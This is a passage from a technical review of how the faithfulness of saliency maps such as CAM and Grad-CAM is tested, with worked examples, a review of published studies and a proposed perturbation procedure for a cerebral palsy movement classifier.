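A low score in one class could mean that the test is insensitive or that the maps are worse for that class. To find out which, the same group created data in which they knew where the classes differed. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 time points of random noise and added one pattern to each at a random position. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend.

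Both classes in each dataset had the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long (60 time points instead of 30). Four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets. ResNet and InceptionTime reached at least 90% accuracy on all of them, except that InceptionTime reached 72% on pulses of different strength.

The researchers computed maps with gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, but again did not test CAM or Grad-CAM. They gave each map two scores. The location score measured how well the highest attributions matched the time points containing the pattern, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The degradation score measured the effect of replacing points with zero or noise.

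The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. The average correlation between the two scores for each class in each dataset ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a map that located the pattern well was hardly more likely to do well in the perturbation test.

The design may explain part of the conflict. The researchers altered as many time points as the pattern occupied, so when the patterns differed in length, they altered 60 points in class 1 but only 30 in class 0. This difference cannot explain all of the conflict, because they altered 60 points in both classes when the patterns differed only in strength.

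A more basic difficulty is that a network need not use the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that it may legitimately rely on a few informative points, such as the start and end of a level shift. A faithful map would then highlight only those points and score poorly on location. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives a similar example from a test whose supposedly correct explanation is a "house", a square joined to a triangle. The square or the triangle alone also led to the right prediction in nearly all cases.

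The evidence can also lie outside the pattern. If the classes differ only in the pattern's length, a model must detect that the pattern stops early to recognise the short one, and the noise beside the pattern is part of that evidence. A faithful map might highlight this noise, which would lower the location score for the short class. The score was lower for that class in three of the four datasets with patterns of different length, but nobody has tested whether highlighted noise was the reason.

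Faithfulness concerns only the model, so *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to score a map against a planted pattern that the trained network does not rely on. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) gives the usual reply that an accurate network probably relies on the pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer adds that this reasoning fails if the data generator accidentally creates another difference, such as a different average value in each class. Even without such a difference, high accuracy does not show which part of the pattern the network uses.

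Taimeskhanov and colleagues could be certain that any saliency in their dead zone was wrong, because no signal from there reached the output. The synthetic study gives no such certainty, because knowing where useful information lies does not establish what the model uses. It is therefore better evidence that perturbation scores are a poor guide to where the classes differ than that they are a poor guide to what the model uses. That still matters for the search for biomarkers, which is about differences between the infants.

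### Three measures on one small network

Researchers have turned faithfulness into several formulas that can contradict each other. Write s(x) for the model's score for its original prediction and R for the features that an explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of the measures for text in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

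A low sufficiency value is good, because it means that the selected features can support the prediction without the rest. A high comprehensiveness value is good, because it means that the prediction depends on them. The table applies both to the max example and to a network that multiplies its inputs, with a = b = 1 and removed inputs set to 0:

| Network | Selected | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
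|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | a | 0 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | a and b | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | a | 1 | 1 |
| a × b | a and b | 0 | 1 |

For max(a, b), selecting a alone gets a perfect score on sufficiency and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness. For a × b, the scores are reversed. The two measures can conflict without either formula being wrong. In max(a, b), a is enough to produce the output but is not necessary for it.

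PGI and PGU behave in the same way. If a map ranks a first and b second in the max example, altering either one doesn't change the output. Both measures are then 0, which is the best possible score for PGU and the worst possible for PGI, so comparing them doesn't show whether the map is good.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the attribution scores themselves and not just the selection. It treats each score as a prediction of how much the output falls per unit of reduction in that feature:

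infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Lower is better, but the best scores depend on which changes the tester includes in the average. For max(a, b), they are as follows:

| Changes included | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| a alone and b alone | 0 and 0 |
| Both together | Any two that add up to 1 |
| All three, equally often | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Infidelity also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in a map changes infidelity but not sufficiency or comprehensiveness, which depend on the ranking of the scores rather than their size. Infidelity is therefore a poor choice for CAM and Grad-CAM maps that software has rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

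Shanklin and colleagues proved that these three measures can conflict even for the same prediction. They built a model with four features and compared three maps, each of which scored best on a different measure. The map with an infidelity of 0 had the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three.

### Is faithfulness incompletely specified?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected, because saying that an explanation "accurately represents the model's behaviour" does not specify what the explanation claims. A map that highlights the wrists could mean that the prediction depends on the wrists, that the wrists alone would support the prediction, or that the prediction would change by a certain amount if the wrists moved differently. Each reading calls for a different test. They treat faithfulness as a single, incompletely specified requirement, so whoever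 evaluates a map must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results.

The evaluator must also justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Because the lender is explaining why an application failed, they argue for comparing the applicant with someone who was only just approved, not with an ideal customer. They find it harder to decide how to treat interactions between factors. Dividing a joint effect among the factors avoids counting it twice, but it can hide the one factor that would help the applicant most if corrected.

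The same reasoning applies to an infant's map. A clinician who reads "the risk is high because of the arms" would expect the risk to fall if the arms moved like those of a low-risk infant. Testing this requires altering the arms and using recordings of real infants for comparison. A researcher looking for biomarkers would want every joint that carries the signal, including duplicates, so altering joints one at a time would be a poor choice.

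The argument is persuasive for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it applies less widely than it may appear to. Shanklin and colleagues support it by rewriting eight measures in a common form and observing that all eight score an explanation by the model's outputs. Only measures that do this fit the form, so the agreement is partly a result of the selection. Zhang and McMillan hold that an explanation should also identify inputs that work through the same internal features as the original prediction. This dispute is about what faithfulness means, and choosing a purpose for the map may not settle it.

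Others see the conflicts as a sign that some measures do not work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used one image classifier and 10,000 small photographs to compare four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, the method that multiplies gradients by the input came first. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, that method came last and the edge detector was one of the two best.

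The measures also agreed poorly with each other. One of them correlates each pixel's score with the effect of altering that pixel alone. Across the five kinds of map, the correlation between this measure and the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Its correlation with the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first ranged from −0.22 to −0.09. No measure ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest value was 0.48. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

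Some of this inconsistency fits the argument of Shanklin and colleagues. SHAP and gradient times input did worse than random when the test removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, because it treated the pixels with the most negative scores as irrelevant. A method may also be more faithful on some images than on others, so it is not necessarily a fault if the ranking of methods changes from image to image.

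The edge detector's success is harder to justify. Tomsett and colleagues explain that it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, which the network can easily do without. The test correctly showed that these areas matter little, but anyone could have guessed that without looking at the network. A map that always ranks the fastest-moving joints first could score well on a skeleton test for the same reason, so such a ranking would be a useful comparison alongside random scores.

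Other failures cannot be justified by any purpose. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, plain removal on one dataset ranked maps higher the more noise they contained. Shanklin and colleagues allow for measurement error as a separate source of disagreement, so the two positions are compatible. A measure can fail even when the choice of comparison is justified, and it can also be reliable but unsuited to the question being asked.

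Tomsett and colleagues advise using several measures, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that evaluators should report where the measures disagree. This advice is sensible if the evaluator first decides which claim each measure tests. Otherwise a developer can run eight measures and emphasise whichever favours the map.

In high-risk windows, the cerebral palsy maps fail tests of both dependence and sufficiency. Changing the speed of the head had almost no effect on the predicted risk, so the prediction did not depend on it. The risk fell when the limbs sped up and the head was left unchanged, so the head's movement was not sufficient to keep the risk high. This also rules out full redundancy between the head and the limbs, at least for these edits, because a head that carried the same evidence would have kept the risk near 0.89. The head could still have carried weaker backup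 evidence. Researchers could test this by speeding up the limbs alone and then the whole body, to see whether adding the head lowers the log-odds further.

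## Running the test and the checks to add

None of the movement studies described so far uses all the controls that their results indicate are needed. The procedure below is a recommendation based on those results, not an established standard.

### A recommended procedure

1. Write down the claim before running anything, naming the class, the joints and the property of movement. An example is "the predicted risk in this window is high because these five joints move slowly". This claim can fail, because it predicts that speeding up those five joints will lower the risk more than speeding up five others.
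2. Rank the joints separately in every window. Use signed scores for the difference between the two classes, if the software provides them.
3. Fix k, the number of top joints, using only the development infants. If several values of k seem reasonable, report all of them, and multiply the smallest p-value by the number of values tried.
4. Edit the movement in both directions at several mild strengths, such as 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.25 times the recorded speed. Drop any strength that takes a joint outside the range of speeds in the training data. Take extra motion from the surrounding video, since five seconds at 1.25 times the speed uses up 6.25 seconds of recording.
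5. Where the software allows it, repeat the edit in one input branch at a time.
6. Average the results for each infant, then report the signed change in log-odds separately for windows with a high and a low predicted risk.
7. Compare the map's group of joints with random groups of the same size, and then with groups of similar anatomy.

Editing the whole skeleton shows how the network responds to a faster wrist, and editing only the velocity branch shows how much of that response comes through that branch. If only the whole-skeleton edit changes the prediction, the network probably detects the faster movement from the positions or bones.

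Log-odds make the two risk groups comparable, and averaging by infant matters because windows from one infant are not independent.

### Random groups of the same size

A size-matched control avoids comparing five head joints with 14 others, as the cerebral palsy study did. The number of ways to choose five joints from 19 is

(19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 11,628

The tester draws 999 of these groups at random, applies the same edit to each, and counts how many have at least as large an effect as the map's group, in the direction the claim predicts. With b for that count and m for the number of random groups,

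p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Suppose speeding up the map's five joints lowers the log-odds by 0.9, and 24 of the 999 random groups lower them by at least as much. Then p = (24 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.025. If 430 random groups do so, p = 0.431, and the map does little better than a typical random choice. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the map's own group as one of the possible draws, so p is never zero. The p-value is the chance that a random choice of joints would do at least this well, not the probability that the map is wrong.

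The computing time is manageable. In the 2024 study of the cerebral palsy model, Pellano and colleagues needed about 120 hours on one graphics card to test random scores on 160 windows, with about 1,850 altered versions of each. That is just under 1.5 seconds per version. At that speed, testing 1,000 groups at one edit strength would take about 24 minutes per window, or about 40 hours for 100 windows.

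When combining windows, it is better to shuffle the joint labels 999 times, applying each shuffle to all the windows at once, than to compare the maps with a fresh random group in each window. One shuffle might turn "left wrist" into "right knee" everywhere, so windows that shared a top group still share one. With fresh groups, if the maps pick the head in almost every window, the effects of the random groups would average out while the effect of the head would not. The head could then look exceptional even when many other fixed groups would have done as well.

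The same test is worth running on the five joints that the map ranks last. Perturbing them should have a smaller effect than perturbing most random groups of five.

Beating random groups is weak evidence, because if a network responds mainly to the limbs, any map that favours the limbs will pass. The tester can add two stricter comparisons. The first is with a ranking of the joints by how fast they move, which doesn't use the network. The second is with a map from a different infant with a similar predicted risk. If that map works equally well, the maps may describe how the model behaves in general, but they don't give a clinician information specific to the infant being assessed.

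### Groups with similar anatomy

Random groups of the same size still differ from the map's group because their joints are usually scattered, while the map's top five joints tend to form one connected patch of the body.

The segment rule in the velocity test makes this worse, because editing five scattered joints could move most of the body, while editing the five head joints moves only the head. The tester should match groups by the number of joints the edit actually moves.

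An anatomically matched control compares the map's group only with connected groups of the same size. There are far fewer of these, so the tester can try them all, but the p-value is coarser. With only 30 other connected groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

The edit should also change the input by a similar amount in each group, since the same multiplier adds much less speed to a head than to a wrist. The closest match for a limb is usually the same limb on the other side of the body. If a map highlights the right leg, for example, the left leg is a good comparison because it has the same number of joints, the same connections and often a similar speed. A larger effect from editing the right leg would then be fairly specific evidence for the map.

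### Does the map depend on the trained weights?

A saliency method might produce much the same map whatever the network had learned. To check for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network learned.

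Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps also changed when networks were trained on shuffled labels. Its pass was less clear on SSIM, an index of image similarity. By that measure, its maps from a randomised network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because coarse, smooth maps score as similar on such an index.

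Later studies mostly agree that Grad-CAM depends on the weights. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Grad-CAM's maps degraded greatly as the weights became random, while those of several other methods did not. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on crop disease, reports the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, averaged over 40 images:

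| Randomised part of the network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Its maps barely depended on the layers that make the final decision.

CAM's scores, however, are Σₖ wₖAₖ(i), so randomising the final weights wₖ will nearly always change them, and CAM will pass. A pass confirms that the software used the weights, but it does not show that the highlighted joints matter.

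Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two deeper problems. One is that a method can get an excellent score by outputting pure noise, which explains nothing. They proved that, under mild conditions, SSIM between two maps is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, and a lower SSIM gives a better score.

The other problem is that a faithful map should partly survive randomising the later weights. If the lower layers ignore part of the input, the output cannot depend on that part, whatever the later weights are. In CAM, for example, suppose two channels have values of (4, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 0) at the hand, shoulder and head. With weights of 3 and −2, the CAM scores are 10, 2 and 0. With new weights of 1 and 1, they are 5, 4 and 0. The head correctly scores 0 both times, and in this example the ranking also stays the same.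 A method that changed the head's score would do better on the randomisation test but be less faithful.

These problems help explain why two tests disagree. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients under randomisation but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction. Randomisation results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test on that task.

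Recent work gives the check a limited role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. This seems right if "necessary" means only that the map must change somewhat. An unchanged map is good reason to reject a method, but the exact size of a change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

The check could still help explain the head's high scores in the cerebral palsy model. Researchers could compute maps from untrained copies of the 70 networks. If the head also ranks first in those maps, its rank probably comes from how the networks connect the joints rather than from anything they learned about cerebral palsy. With only 19 joints, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically varies by about 0.24 either side of zero, so the comparison would need many windows and several sets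 of random weights.

### Planting a known cue

Researchers don't know which joints the cerebral palsy model should highlight, but they can train another network on images where they control which features predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted them, and then altered the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that used only the birds would be right half the time on average. About 70 of the 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so those networks must have used the alterations.

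The researchers tested five saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, and measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved that consistently. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP did best, averaging 69%, compared with about 40% for a random map.

*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) gives figures for both CAM and Grad-CAM on synthetic images. It measures the overlap between the map and the correct region, divided by the total area that either of them covers:

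| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| CAM | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 30.7% |
| VA-GAN | 87.2% |
| Integrated CX-GAN | 91.4% |

The last two methods generate a changed version of the image instead of reading scores from a classifier's late layer. CAM and Grad-CAM may have scored low even if they highlighted the right place. If the correct region is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, a blob of 18 by 18 centred on it scores 100/324, or 31%. Coarse maps score much lower on this measure for this reason, but a map of 19 joints does not have this problem.

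More complicated evidence is harder to recover. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) trained networks on small images containing a letter and two boxes. One rule gave the label 1 only if both boxes were present. They checked every combination of objects to confirm that the network followed the intended rule. Ten leading saliency methods did reasonably well on average when one object decided the label. When the rule involved several objects, none reached an average overlap of 50%, and some maps highlighted irrelevant objects. Movement patterns probably resemble the harder case, since clinicians judge how the whole body moves.

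A saliency map can also highlight a planted cue just because the cue is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks for which a watermark predicted the label with networks for which it did not, including some trained on images without watermarks. All five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in every case. Grad-CAM does not appear to have been among them, but the result shows why a planted-feature test needs a control network for which the cue does not predict the label.

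For a movement classifier, the test could work as follows:

1. Give each infant's recording a label of 0 or 1 by coin toss, ignoring the diagnosis.
2. Slow the left arm to 0.8 times its recorded speed in every recording labelled 1.
3. Train a network of the same design and confirm that it predicts the labels well for new infants.
4. Compute the maps. The left arm should rank first for both labels, because an arm at normal speed is evidence for 0.
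5. Train a control network on recordings in which half of each class has a slowed left arm. Its maps should not favour that arm.

Researchers can also use the planted network to check the perturbation test. Restoring the arm's speed should move the prediction towards 0, and editing other joints should barely change it. If the test misses an effect they built in, it is not ready to use on the real model.

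*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used planted shapes to check evaluation scores in this way. The backgrounds carried no information about the label, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much confidence falls when only the highlighted area remains, correlated least with the maps' true quality. ROAD, which compares removing the most and least relevant pixels, did better. This is encouraging for carefully designed perturbation tests, although the networks may not have used every pixel of a shape.

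Success with a planted cue shows only that a saliency method can find that kind of cue in that kind of network. The real model may combine many weaker signals, and its maps could still be wrong.

### Why stability is no substitute

After PGI and PGU gave disappointing results on everyday actions, Pellano and colleagues concluded that stability was the more dependable measure. But a map can be perfectly stable and explain nothing about what the model uses, for example if it gives the head a score of 1 and every other joint 0.1 for every input.

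A faithful map can also be unstable. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, a = 1.00 and b = 0.99. A gradient map correctly gives all the credit to a. If b rises to 1.01, the credit moves entirely to b, although the output changes by only 0.01.

Pellano and colleagues used a measure called relative input stability. Write x for one of the network's inputs, e for the map's scores, and x′ and e′ for their values after a small edit. The measure is the largest value, over all edits that leave the predicted class unchanged, of

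‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

The double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. A constant map has e = e′, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

Beating random scores on this measure means little. The researchers must have drawn new random scores after each edit, because fixed ones would also have gotten a 0. So almost any map that changes gradually with the input will beat scores that change completely every time.

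The results for the cerebral palsy ensemble include some enormous values:

| Input | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 |
| Bones | 14.0 | 14.6 | 53.5 |
| Velocity | 3,585,403 | 2,888,249 | 18,641,327 |

The likely cause is the constant offset, which leaves the velocity input almost unchanged, so the formula divides by almost zero.

The published numbers allow a rough test of this explanation. All three rows come from the same edits and the same changes in the maps, so they differ mainly in the denominator. For CAM, the velocity value is about 91,000 times the position value, which suggests that the relative change in velocity was about 91,000 times smaller. In the ten individual networks, the ratio ranges from 75,000 to 135,000. If a typical position changed by 5%, a typical velocity changed by less than 0.0001%. This fits the explanation well and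 suggests that the adjustment for trunk length had no real effect, because it would otherwise have changed the velocities far more.

The study of everyday actions shows that constant offsets do not always cancel out of the velocity input. It also used constant offsets, but for the writing action, CAM's velocity value was only 1,288 at an offset of 2.5 cm, about seven times the position value of 174, and it fell to 77 at 80 cm. If the velocity input had stayed the same, the denominator would have stayed at ε, and the value should have risen as larger offsets changed the maps more. The offsets must therefore have changed the velocity input. The software may have shifted the recorded frames but not the blank frames that fill out short recordings, which would create a jump between them.

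The explanation is thus well supported for the cerebral palsy model, but only inspecting the denominators would show whether it is right. Pellano and colleagues did this for a related measure in the study of everyday actions, and traced its huge values to tiny changes in the prediction. Until someone inspects the denominators for velocity, Grad-CAM's lower value is no reason to prefer it for finding velocity-related signs of cerebral palsy.

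The numerator is also a problem because it divides by each joint's score. Some scores are exactly 0 in the sample map that Pellano and colleagues published later, more of them under Grad-CAM than under CAM. The 2024 paper does not describe how the software handles these joints, and the choice could affect the two methods differently.

A more useful stability test would shift each joint by the motion tracker's usual error and count how often the five top-ranked joints stay the same. To test stability under changes in velocity, the tester should change the speed itself, perhaps by 2%, and report the numerator and denominator separately. A map that changes with every small tracking error would be of little use in a clinic, even if it were faithful.

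### Which conclusions each result permits

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The map's group beats random and anatomically matched groups, in the predicted direction and at mild strengths | The model responds unusually strongly to this property of these joints, in the class tested |
| The group beats random groups but not matched ones | The map may have found a suitable region of the body, but there is no good evidence for these particular joints |
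| Another infant's map does equally well | The map may describe the model in general, but not this infant in particular |
| The effect appears only at extreme strengths | The model responds to unusual inputs, and its response to ordinary movement remains unknown |
| The effect appears in only one class | The conclusion applies to that class, and the test may be insensitive in the other |
| The whole-skeleton edit has an effect, but the velocity-branch edit does not | The model responds to the changed movement, but probably through positions or bones |
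| The map's group does no better than random groups | The test does not support the map for this property, though other properties or duplicate features may matter |
| The lowest-ranked joints have a larger effect than an equal number of top joints | The ranking is misleading for this edit, unless the map has hidden strong negative scores |
| The map stays the same after randomisation of all the weights | The map does not explain what the model learned |
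| The map changes after randomisation | The map depends on the weights, but may still highlight the wrong joints |
| The map finds a planted cue, and the control network's map does not | The method can detect this kind of cue in this kind of network |
| The map is stable under small edits | Small errors in tracking are unlikely to change the map, which may or may not be faithful |
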